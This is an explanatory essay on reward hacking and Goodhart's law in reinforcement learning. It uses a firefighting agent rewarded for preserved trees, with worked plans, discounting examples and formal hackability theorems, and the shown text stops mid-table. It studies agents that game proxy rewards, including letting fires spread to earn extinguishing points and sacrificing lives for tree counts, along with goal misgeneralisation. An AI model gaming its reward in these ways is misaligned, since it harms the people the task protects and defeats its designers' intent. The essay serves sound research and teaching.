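# Proxy failure in hand-designed reward functions: the case of counting preserved trees

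## Reward functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The designer provides a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a score after each step, and the agent learns to increase its total score. For an agent that fights forest fires, one easy rule is to count the trees still standing when the fire is out. The designer wants as little damage as possible, and the tree count is usually a good guide to that because a fire that burns few trees tends to destroy little else. But the count leaves out other damage, such as firefighters' deaths and burnt houses, so an agent that becomes very good at raising it may become worse at limiting the damage overall.

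The tree-counting agent is an illustration that makes the mechanism easy to follow. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a count of preserved trees and found it gaming the count. But researchers have studied many similar rewards that are easy to write down and overlap only partly with the goal.

### How a reward function steers an agent

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard version. At every step the world is in some state, which for the fire might be a map of the burning patches, the wind, and the positions of the crews. The agent picks an action, such as sending a crew, dropping water, waiting, or cutting a firebreak (a strip cleared of trees and other fuel so that fire cannot cross it). A transition rule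 gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives a number. The agent's policy is its rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one full run, from ignition until the fire is out.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

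Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ gives later rewards less weight. The choice of γ can change what the agent does. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that the agent receives the tree count as its reward once, when the fire is out. Saving 1,000 trees in a fire that lasts 100 steps then brings a return of about 366, while saving 950 trees in 50 steps brings about 575. The agent would let 50 more trees burn to finish sooner, even though nobody intended to reward speed.

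Training optimizes only expected return. If two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order, they define the same task, whatever numbers they use. If something the designer cares about never changes the reward, it doesn't affect which policy has the highest expected return.

Designers write reward functions by hand because the rules can be easy to code and read, and nobody has to grade thousands of simulated fires. A fire simulator already tracks every tree, so counting the preserved ones takes one line of code. The main alternative is to learn the reward from human or automated feedback, which Karwowski and colleagues describe as increasingly popular but difficult in its own way. The right data can be hard to collect and interpret. Also, as the agent improves, it moves into situations unlike the ones on which the learned reward was accurate. A learned reward is therefore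 still a proxy, and switching to one does not eliminate the problem.

### What the tree count leaves out

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy reward is the measurable quantity that the designer rewards instead. Karwowski and colleagues think of a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true objective across some range of policies but is not robustly aligned with it. For example, among clumsy fire-fighting policies, those that save more trees probably also save more houses, but this may not hold among the expert policies that training searches for.

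A reward that counts only surviving trees ignores deaths, homes, the safety of fire crews and money. A fire that kills forty people earns the same reward as one that kills nobody if the same number of trees survive. The agent loses no reward by sending firefighters into the path of the flames to save a few more pines, or by flying an aircraft all day to save one tree. The count also weights all trees equally, so a sapling counts as much as a three-hundred-year-old oak, and a common plantation species as much as a rare one. Nothing that happens after the episode ends affects the reward, so the agent can collect it in full while leaving brush and dead wood that a mild fire would have cleared and that can fuel a later fire.

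A fuller score, such as one point of damage per tree lost, 20 per crew member and 100 per civilian, would be less crude but still a proxy.

If houses and trees always burned together, an agent rewarded only for preserving trees would protect houses too, and leaving houses out of the reward function would do no harm. The omission does harm when some available action saves trees but sacrifices houses, and the agent is capable enough to find it. Researchers call the result reward hacking: the agent raises the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective.

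### From monetary targets to a general rule

Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once someone uses it as a target. The law comes from monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper by Goodhart, describes how the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971 and found operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

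*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account apparently written by Goodhart and posted on an anonymous central-banking blog, gives the background. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation adopted the quantity of money as an intermediate target. This quantity can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control something.

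According to the same account, the remark was a joke based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The blog gives no origin for the text, so it deserves some caution, but Goodhart similarly told an interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data* that the law was a throwaway line in a speech.

Others had similar ideas around the same time. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the American social scientist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea first. He held that the more an indicator matters in social decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. The management scholar Steven Kerr observed in a 1975 essay, which he updated in 1995 as *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, that most organisms learn which activities are rewarded and then do those, often neglecting everything else.

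The best-known wording of the law came two decades later, from a different field. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

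Strathern's sentence is about measures in general and omits the "tend to" of Goodhart's original, which described a tendency in the correlation between two quantities. Taken literally, her version is too strong, since plenty of targets work tolerably well. For reinforcement learning, Karwowski and colleagues use a more careful version, in which increasing the proxy at first improves the true objective too, but makes it worse once the correlation breaks. In their simulated tests, only a minority of runs showed this rise and fall.

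### Four ways the link can break

Goodhart's law states that the link between a metric and a goal breaks when the metric becomes a target, but it does not explain how. Garrabrant listed four mechanisms in a 2017 online post, and Manheim and Garrabrant then worked them out more formally. In their set-up, a regulator has a goal G and a metric M, each of which assigns a number to every state of the world. The regulator cannot act on G directly, so it selects states in which M reaches some threshold. They do not discuss forests, but each mechanism has a natural example involving trees.

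The simplest case is **regressional Goodhart**, in which the metric is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. Suppose for now that the goal is the true number of surviving trees, which the agency estimates from aerial images where shadows can be mistaken for crowns and small trees are hidden under large ones. Suppose also that the true number is normally distributed across stands, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30, and that the error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A stand with a measured count of 1,060 then contains about 1,030 trees on average. Choosing the stand with the highest count favors large positive errors as well as more trees, so only half of that stand's apparent advantage over the average should be expected to be real.

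Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four variants, because the stand with the highest count is still, on average, better than an ordinary stand. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this variant as the easiest to overcome, by using Bayes' rule to shrink each count towards the average by as much as its error warrants. This correction lowers the estimate for the stand with the highest count. It doesn't change the ranking if all the images are equally noisy, but it can if dense forest is harder to count than open forest.

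Part of Goodhart's original observation may have been of this kind. A central bank that picks the best-fitting of several measures of money has probably picked one whose fit was partly luck, and that fit has the most room to worsen. But the effect is mild only for some distributions of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that optimising the measure can harm the goal when very large errors are common enough.

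In **extremal** Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal under ordinary conditions, but strong selection on the metric moves the world out of those conditions. Suppose an agency has data on stands of low and middling density, where more trees go with a healthier forest and smaller losses. An agent that maximises the tree count will favour the densest stand available, which may also be the most flammable because the crowns touch and fire can spread between them. The relationship in the data would then reverse at high density, and maximising the count would lead the agent there.

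Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to extremal failure. The first is an oversimplified model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve; the line fits well within the observed range but not beyond it. The second is a change of regime, in which a different process takes over past some boundary. One of their examples, which would also matter in a fire, is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can measure. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Studying the old data more closely does not help much, because they include no cases from the region where the failure occurs.

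The **causal** mechanism requires an intervention, while the first two need only selection among states that already exist. In the records, high tree counts go with low damage partly because they share causes, such as a wet spring or a crew that arrived early. Planting seedlings raises the count without changing those causes, so it prevents no damage. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades.

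Even if the designer understands how trees, weather and damage relate, the relationship can break when somebody acts on it. This makes the causal variant especially relevant to reinforcement learning, where the agent's task is to act on the world. If the agent can plant trees and the count does not exclude new ones, it can raise the count by planting seedlings. Learned rewards have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical language model whose learned reward favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising that reward produces longer answers that are no better.

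The last mechanism, the **adversarial** one, involves a second party with its own aims. A contractor paid for each surviving tree may schedule the survey flight for the week before the scorched pines lose their needles, so that they still count as surviving. A familiar example is the cobra bounty in colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to hand in dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also qualify the story with "supposedly".

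Goodhart returned to this case much later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who can falsify, at a known cost, the data that go into a prediction formula. If the cost rises with the square of the falsification, people falsify an item in proportion to its weight in the formula, and the resulting prediction error is proportional to the square of that weight. So if an agency doubles the weight of the tree count in a landowner's score, the landowner fakes twice as many trees and the error in the score quadruples. A statistician who knows the costs can correct the predictions by subtracting the expected cheating in advance. But people still cheat, at some expense and to no benefit, because anyone who stopped would have the expected cheating subtracted anyway.

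It is not obvious whether an artificial agent belongs under this heading. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of incentives, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A contractor starts with a goal, such as profit or an easy life, but an agent trained from nothing does not, so in this model the metric is its only goal. It can exploit the counting method without any hostility to the person who chose it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. It excludes this case because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger models.

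The mechanisms often occur together. For example, an agent that plants seedlings in the densest stand, in the corner where the images are least reliable, would combine at least three of them.

### Three failures that look alike

If the agent fights a real fire and the village burns down, the reward function may not be at fault.

In the first case, the reward was wrong. The agent's reward was the number of trees preserved, so it learned to earn a high reward by keeping its crews in the forest while the village burned.

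In the second case, the reward was right but the agent failed to learn from it. The designer penalised deaths and burnt houses, but evacuating a village takes many steps to improve the reward, and the agent never came across the full sequence during training. Its policy is poor and earns a low reward.

In the third, less familiar case, the reward was right and the agent scored well throughout training, but the village lay on the eastern edge of the map in every training fire. Protecting the people and protecting the eastern edge earned identical rewards, so training could not favour one goal over the other, and the agent learned to protect the edge. When a fire came with the village in the west, the agent still protected the eastern edge. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently but pursues a goal that matched the reward only under training conditions.

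To tell which of these happened, the designer needs to know both the reward and the damage, on the training fires and on new ones, and not just that a village burnt.

| Failure | Reward earned in training | Damage in training | Damage on unfamiliar fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | High, once the agent optimises hard | High |
| Right reward, poor learning | Low | High | High |
| Right reward, goal that holds only in training | High | Low | High |

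Rewriting the reward function helps only in the first case. Longer training or better exploration helps in the second but can make the first worse. In the third, the training fires need to vary more, with villages in the west, in valleys, or in unlikely places.

The failures can also hide one another. An agent that learns poorly from the tree count may look safe because it is not yet skilled enough to find policies that sacrifice houses to preserve trees. Its designer sees tree counts rise and damage fall, concludes that the reward function is sound, and trains the agent further, which may give it the skill to find those policies.

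## A worked example: four ways to fight one fire

This example uses fictional numbers, small enough to check by hand, to show where the tree count and the true objective differ. A fire is approaching a forest of 100 trees beside a village, and an agent directing the fire crews can choose between four plans.

The agent's reward is the tree count. A damage score stands in for the true objective. It adds one point for each tree lost, 20 for each crew member killed and 100 for each civilian killed. *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) uses the same weights to score simulated firefighting teams. In this example, a tree counts as lost whether it burns or the crews cut it down.

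In plan A the crews do nothing. The fire burns 70 trees and kills two villagers. In plan B they cut a firebreak around the village, which costs 15 trees. Another 45 trees burn, but the fire never reaches the houses and nobody dies. In plan C the crews cut five trees to defend the densest stand. Only 25 trees burn, but one villager dies while the crews are in the forest. In plan D they attack the front of the fire. This holds the fire to 18 trees, but three crew members and one villager die.

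| Plan | Trees cut | Trees burnt | Crew deaths | Civilian deaths | Tree count | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 70 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 70 + 200 = 270 |
| B: firebreak round the village | 15 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| C: defend the densest stand | 5 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 30 + 100 = 130 |
| D: attack the fire's front | 0 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 82 | 18 + 60 + 100 = 178 |

The crew deaths in plan D are plausible. *Attempting a Frontal Assault on a Fire*, safety guidance for American fire crews from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, describes the tactic as potentially dangerous. It is safer to start where the fire is less active or moving away from the crew.

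An agent that maximises the tree count picks plan D. An agent that minimises damage picks plan B, which has the second-lowest tree count of the four. Moving from A to B saves ten trees and two lives, so damage falls by 210. Moving from B to C saves another 30 trees, but a civilian dies, so damage rises by 70. Moving from C to D saves 12 more trees but loses three crew members, so damage rises by another 48. From B to D, the tree count rises from 40 to 82 and damage rises from 60 to 178.

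A beginner that can only carry out plans A and B would choose B, the best of the four. It switches to C once it learns to defend a stand of trees and to D once it learns to coordinate a frontal attack, and each switch increases both the reward and the damage.

### Why correlation is not enough

Across the four plans, the correlation between tree count and damage is about −0.19, but only because plan A has the lowest count and the most damage. Among plans B, C and D, the correlation is +0.99, so saving more trees goes with more damage.

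El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a strong Goodhart's law when, among the highest values of a measure, higher values go with worse results, as they do here. Their proof concerns random errors, but nothing in this example is random. The plans that save the most trees do so by taking crews away from the village or putting them in danger.

Even a fairly strong correlation would not make it safe to choose the highest count. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour, the "base policy", in mind. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did.

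Suppose that before anyone trained the agent, a local fire brigade had faced ten identical fires. It did nothing in five of them, cut the firebreak in four and defended the dense stand in one. The correlation between count and damage over these ten fires is about −0.53, so the tree count looks like a decent guide to damage. But an agent that maximises the count chooses plan D every time, for a damage of 178, which is slightly worse than the brigade's average of 172.

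Whether the agent's behavior counts as reward hacking under this definition depends on the brigade's record, though. If the brigade had done nothing in eight of the ten fires and used plans B and C once each, its average damage would have been 235. The agent's 178 would then be an improvement and wouldn't count as reward hacking, even though plan B would have done a third of the damage. The definition is useful for deciding whether to replace the brigade with the agent, but it doesn't measure how much better the agent could have done with another reward.

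Medicine has a well-known case of the same problem. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with more deaths from heart disease. Follow-up trials then linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a measure associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

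### What counts as a preserved tree

So far, a tree that the crews cut down has counted as lost. A designer might reasonably count only burnt trees instead, since cutting firebreaks is part of the job. But then the agent could follow a fifth plan and fell all 100 trees before the fire arrives. This would destroy the whole forest, but the agent would get a perfect score because no trees burned.

Murray, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Forest Fire Prevention*, trained an agent to place firebreaks in a simulated forest, divided into a grid of cells, to minimise the expected number of cells that burn. A firebreak removes all the vegetation from its cell so that it can no longer burn, which means that clearing the entire forest would bring the number of burnt cells to zero. Only a separate rule prevented the agent from doing this. The rule allowed firebreaks in at most 5% of the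 cells, or 80 cells on the largest grid of 40 by 40. Murray and colleagues justify this limit by the cost of firebreaks.

A limit like this can also exclude good plans. In the example, 5% of the forest is five trees, so the limit would prevent the agent from felling the forest but would also rule out plan B, which requires cutting 15.

If felled trees count as lost, the agent no longer gains by clearing the forest, but it has less reason to cut firebreaks. The firebreak in plan B requires felling 15 trees and reduces the number that burn from 70 to 45, so the count improves by ten. If it had required felling 26 trees, the count would have been 29, one less than if the agent did nothing. The agent would have left the village to burn, even though the firebreak would have reduced damage from 270 to 71.

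The problem gets worse if the agent must decide before it knows whether there will be a fire. Cutting the firebreak destroys 15 trees for certain but saves 25 only if a fire comes, so it raises the expected tree count only if the chance of a fire is above 60%. The damage score also includes the two lives the firebreak saves in a fire, which are together worth 200 points, so by that score the firebreak is worth cutting if the chance is above about 7%.

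Forest researchers disagree about the same counting rule in practice. Hanson (2022), in *Cumulative Severity of Thinned and Unthinned Forests in a Large California Wildfire*, studied a 2021 fire that burned through 13 areas of forest where loggers had removed some of the trees about twenty years earlier. Hanson added the trees lost to this thinning to those lost in the fire, measuring both by the cross-sectional area of the trunks. For example, if thinning removes 38% of a stand and the fire then kills 18% of what remains, the total loss is 49%.

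Hanson compared pairs of points, one inside the thinned areas and one in unthinned forest nearby. In the corrected results from 2025, the total loss was higher at the thinned point in 186 pairs, equal in 16 and lower in 128.

Loehle (2025), in *Comment on Hanson, C.T. Cumulative Severity of Thinned and Unthinned Forests*, took Hanson's original table and removed the losses from thinning. When only deaths from the fire were counted, the thinned plots lost 22.5% on average and the unthinned ones 39.6%. This difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that thinning protected the remaining trees. Loehle also argues that small thinned plots understate the benefit, because a fire that arrives in the treetops can stay there. He questions the total as well, which "seems to presume that a count of trees per se is an ecological benefit".

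*Carbon costs of different pathways for reducing fire hazard* reports a larger difference. In a simulated wildfire in California's Sierra Nevada, potential tree mortality was about five times higher in untreated stands than in mechanically treated ones. This figure also leaves out the trees removed by the treatment, so it doesn't contradict Hanson's result. Hanson works at the Earth Island Institute, an environmental organisation, and Loehle at a research body that serves the forest-products industry, which may be part of why they prefer different totals. But more data on tree deaths would not settle whether a felled tree should count as a loss, because that depends on what the forest is for.

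### Rewards that arrive while the fire burns

The tree count comes only at the end of the fire, which gives an inexperienced agent little to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards at each step. These rewards can create new problems, even when each one sounds sensible.

Suppose the agent loses one point per step for every tree on fire. If all 100 trees burn out in a single step, it loses 100 points. If it confines the fire to five trees that burn for 30 steps, it loses 150. The agent scores higher by letting the whole forest burn, because a tree that has burnt out adds no further penalty. The penalty measures how long trees burn rather than how many the fire destroys.

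This calculation ignores discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the small fire loses the agent about 130 points, which is still worse than burning down the forest. With a discount factor of 0.95, it loses only about 79, and the agent gets a higher return by saving the 95 trees. Whether the penalty works can therefore depend on the discount factor, which designers may choose for unrelated reasons.

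*HIVEX* (2025), a set of simulated environmental tasks for teams of agents, has a related penalty in its wildfire task. The agent loses 0.01 points for each step the fire burns, no matter how many trees are burning, and gains ten points when the fire goes out, whether or not the agent helped. These two terms alone would give the agent nine points for a fire that burns everything and goes out after 100 steps, but five for a small fire that takes 500 steps to put out. Other terms in the reward offset this, including one that gives up to five points for each burning tree the agent extinguishes.

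But rewarding the agent for each tree it extinguishes gives it a reason to let the fire spread first. Suppose the reward is one point per tree and a fire has just spread to four trees. If the agent puts it out at once, it earns four points. If it waits until 30 trees are burning and then puts them all out, it earns 30. Discounting discourages waiting only if the fire spreads slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting gives a higher discounted return as long as the fire reaches 30 trees within about 200 steps.

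Only a capable agent can gain by waiting. A beginner that can put out just four trees before the rest burn gets no benefit from it.

*LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (2025) gives formulas for a similar reward. The agent receives five points for each tree it extinguishes, so it earns 20 for putting out the four-tree fire and 150 if it first lets the fire grow to 30 trees. It loses 0.01 points for every step with a burning tree, so waiting 100 steps loses it only one point. It also loses 50 points when a tree burns too close to the village. If this penalty applies at every such step, three steps are enough to make waiting worse than putting the fire out early, but the penalty doesn't affect fires elsewhere. These totals follow from the formulas and are not evidence that trained agents behaved this way. A designer can remove the incentive to wait by also subtracting points for each tree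 that catches fire, as a later section explains.

### How much should a life weigh?

If the designer replaces the tree count with the damage score, the agent chooses plan B, but this choice depends on the weights. If each civilian death adds w points and the weight of a crew member stays at 20, the damage is 70 + 2w for plan A, 60 for plan B, 30 + w for plan C and 78 + w for plan D.

| Civilian weight w | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Least damage |
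|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 78 | C |
| 20 | 110 | 60 | 50 | 98 | C |
| 30 | 130 | 60 | 60 | 108 | B and C |
| 100 | 270 | 60 | 130 | 178 | B |
| 1,000 | 2,070 | 60 | 1,030 | 1,078 | B |

The best plan changes from C to B at a civilian weight of 30. A designer who gave civilians the same weight as crew members, 20, would get an agent that lets a villager die to save 30 trees. With the crew weight at 20, plan D is not the best at any civilian weight, because of its crew deaths. It is best only if the crew weight is below 4 and the civilian weight is also low. Counting only trees amounts to setting both weights to zero.

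In this forest, any weight above 30, whether 31 or a million, leads to plan B because nobody dies under that plan. In other cases, a reasonably large weight may not be enough to guarantee a good choice.

Now suppose that the forest has 1,000 trees instead of 100, and that each plan loses ten times as many trees but the same number of people. With the original weights, the damage is 900 for plan A, 600 for B, 400 for C and 340 for D. Plan D now scores best, as it did under the tree count, even though it kills four people. With a civilian weight of 100, the agent will accept a civilian death to save more than 100 trees. No plan involved that trade in the small forest, but several do in the large one. Plan B would score best again only if the civilian weight exceeded 360.

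Other ways of combining the losses have similar problems. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) studies a simulated aerial firefighting mission and gives equal weight to burnt area, cost, emissions and casualties, after scaling each to its maximum. The scaling implies how many trees a life is worth, even though nobody has to state the number. In the 100-tree forest, for example, the worst figures among the four plans are 70 trees lost and four deaths. If we count only these two losses, divide each by its worst figure and weight them equally, one death counts as much as 17.5 trees, and plan C comes out best.

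If someone added a plan that killed 40 people, a death would count for only 1.75 trees, and plan D would come out best. The agent's choice would change because of a plan nobody would use. A designer can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance, but must then choose the scale.

The damage score is still a proxy, whatever its weights. It has no term for houses, the cost of the operation or the state of the forest afterwards, and an agent that optimised it hard could exploit any of these gaps.

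People may also disagree about what to include in the reward function, and this can change the best policy completely. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, modelled part of a national forest in Oregon over 100 years. Each time lightning started a fire, the policy determined whether to fight it or let it burn. They considered five things people might care about: firefighting costs, timber, ecology, air quality and recreation. Optimising for only one of these tended to give a trivial policy of fighting every fire or none.

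They then combined these into rewards for different groups. The best policy for homeowners, whose reward covered only smoke and recreation, was to fight about 80% of fires. Smoke was a reason to fight every fire, but occasional fires clear the undergrowth and leave the open pine forest that hikers and campers prefer. The best policy for timber companies was to let most fires burn, because this increased the harvest in the simulation. A reward meant to represent politicians who don't pay for firefighting led to much the same policy, but for ecological reasons.

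McGregor and colleagues searched for these policies with a fast approximation of their simulator, then tested them on the full version. With about 50 runs per policy, only the homeowners' policy was clearly better than the alternatives, so the exact rankings for the other groups are uncertain. Still, a homeowner and a timber company could each write a sensible reward for the same forest and get agents that respond to lightning fires in nearly opposite ways.

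## What has been proved about optimising a proxy

A person can check four plans by hand, but a real agent chooses among too many policies for that. Several theorems give conditions under which raising a proxy can lower the true objective, or must eventually do so. A forest fire only partly meets their assumptions, and the fit is especially poor when the proxy is a tree count, which cannot exceed the number of trees.

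### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

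Two rewards are hackable if some policy π′ does better than another policy π under one reward and worse under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The worked example contains such a pair. Plan B, the firebreak round the village, leaves 40 trees and 60 points of damage. Plan C, defending the densest stand, leaves 70 trees and 130 points of damage. The tree count is therefore hackable with respect to the damage score. Of the six pairs that the four plans form, three have one plan that leaves both more trees and more damage than the other: B and C, B and D, and C and D. The other three pairs all include plan A, which has the fewest trees and the most damage. For an agent that could carry out only A and B, the tree count is unhackable, because both scores favour B.

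Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for simple reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so switching policies cannot raise it. Two equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, so they cannot conflict. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable, such as a true objective and a simpler proxy that never contradicts it.

For the four plans, one such proxy takes away a point for each civilian death. Plan B has no civilian deaths, C and D have one each, and A has two. The damage score ranks the plans in the same order, except that it also separates C from D. Switching to a plan with fewer civilian deaths therefore never increases damage among these four.

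This stops being true once the agent can choose at random. Suppose it follows plan B with probability 7/12 and plan A otherwise. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.83 and the expected damage is 147.5. Plan C has one civilian death and 130 points of damage, so switching from C to this lottery reduces expected civilian deaths but increases expected damage.

The odds of 7/12 come from the argument that Skalse and colleagues use for policies of this kind. They mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, here B and A. A lottery that picks B half the time has the same expected civilian deaths as plan C, and one that picks B two-thirds of the time has the same expected damage. Any lottery between these two is better than C on civilian deaths and worse on damage, and 7/12 is the midpoint. The conflict disappears only if, for every policy, the lottery that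 matches it under one reward also matches it under the other. In that case the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, which makes them equivalent.

Many agents follow a stationary policy, which gives the probability of each action in the current state, rather than picking a whole plan at the start. Mixing these probabilities is different from mixing plans. An agent that mixes two plans might flip one coin and then walk to the left or right end of a corridor, while an agent that mixes the action probabilities would flip a coin at every step. For stationary policies, the proof uses discounted visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later visits. The expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count.

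This lets us picture the proof as a map. Each policy is a point, each reward is a steady slope, and policies with the same return lie along straight contour lines. If the contour lines of two rewards cross, some direction goes uphill on one slope and downhill on the other. A small step in that direction gives two policies that the rewards rank differently. The rewards agree on every pair of policies only if both slopes rise in exactly the same direction, and then the rewards are equivalent.

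The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. The proof needs such a region because it relies on small changes to a policy in any direction. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must be equivalent unless one of them is trivial, however the fire spreads. The theorem also holds for the policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and for those that nearly always take the same action in a given state. A designer therefore can't rule out a conflict just by assuming that the trained agent will be competent or will explore very little.

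Finite sets of policies allow more unhackable proxies, as the example of counting civilian deaths showed. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. They gradually change the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order reverses, and use the reward at that point as the proxy.

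*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem. The theorem fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line, as they always do when there are only two policies. Any reward must rank plans A and B in the same order as the damage score, in the opposite order, or equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The tree count is safe for an agent limited to A and B only because it is equivalent to the damage score on those two plans.

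The theorem for finite sets establishes that a safe proxy exists, but not that the tree count is one, and finding a safe proxy requires knowing a lot about the true objective. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally, a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is not. The attic-only reward scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two rooms is better. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as their combined importance is less than that of any single thing that remains.

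The tree count gets this backwards, since a civilian death does as much damage as 100 lost trees. A reward that counts only civilian deaths does better. If crews were never at risk and the results of each plan were certain, that reward would be unhackable in a forest of 100 trees, because losing the whole forest does no more damage than one civilian death. It would be hackable in a forest of 1,000 trees.

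### Hackable rewards that do no harm

The reward for avoiding civilian deaths is hackable once the agent can use lotteries, yet an agent that maximises it still picks plan B, which does the least damage. The rewards conflict over plan C and a lottery, and a fully trained agent would use neither. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every pair of policies that the rewards rank differently, including pairs that training would never produce.

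*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares the optimised policy with a base policy, is less strict. Under that definition, maximising the civilian reward could not count as hacking in this example, because no base policy does less damage than plan B.

### When the simulator is wrong

An agent with the right reward can have the same problem if it trains in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. It proves the matching result that, on any set of policies with an open region, an imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same return. For finite sets of policies, the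 guarantee of a safe alternative that holds for rewards does not carry over to simulators.

The proof uses the direction in which a small change of policy increases the return fastest. If this direction differs between the simulator and reality at any policy, some small change raises the return in one and lowers it in the other. If the direction is the same at every policy, all policies rank the same way in both. The same argument gives a second proof of the theorem about rewards.

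Small errors of ranking may not matter, so the paper also works out how large they can get. Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and let N = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the simulator gives to any set of next states. Rearranging the paper's bound, the largest possible reversal is

δN(N − 1) / (1 + δ(N − 1))

With an error of one percentage point and a discount factor of 0.9, the reversal is at most about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can reach almost 50 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One policy could then score nearly 50 points higher than another in the simulator and nearly 50 points lower in a real fire. Most simulators with that error would do better than this worst case. But the guarantee is weakest over long horizons, and a fire agent has to plan far ahead because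 a firebreak helps only when the fire reaches it.

### Spending what the reward leaves out

The theorems so far show that a harmful switch exists. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when an agent must end up doing harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and a limited resource forces trade-offs between all the attributes.

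For the fire, the attributes could be the trees and the village, and the resource could be 100 crew hours. Suppose x hours spent on the trees save 10√x trees, worth one point each, and y hours spent on the village prevent 20√y points of damage. The first hours on each do the most good because crews deal with the easiest and most urgent jobs first.

| Hours on trees | Hours on village | Trees saved | Village damage prevented | Total benefit |
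|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 22 | 195 | 217 |
| 20 | 80 | 45 | 179 | 224 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 141 | 212 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 63 | 158 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

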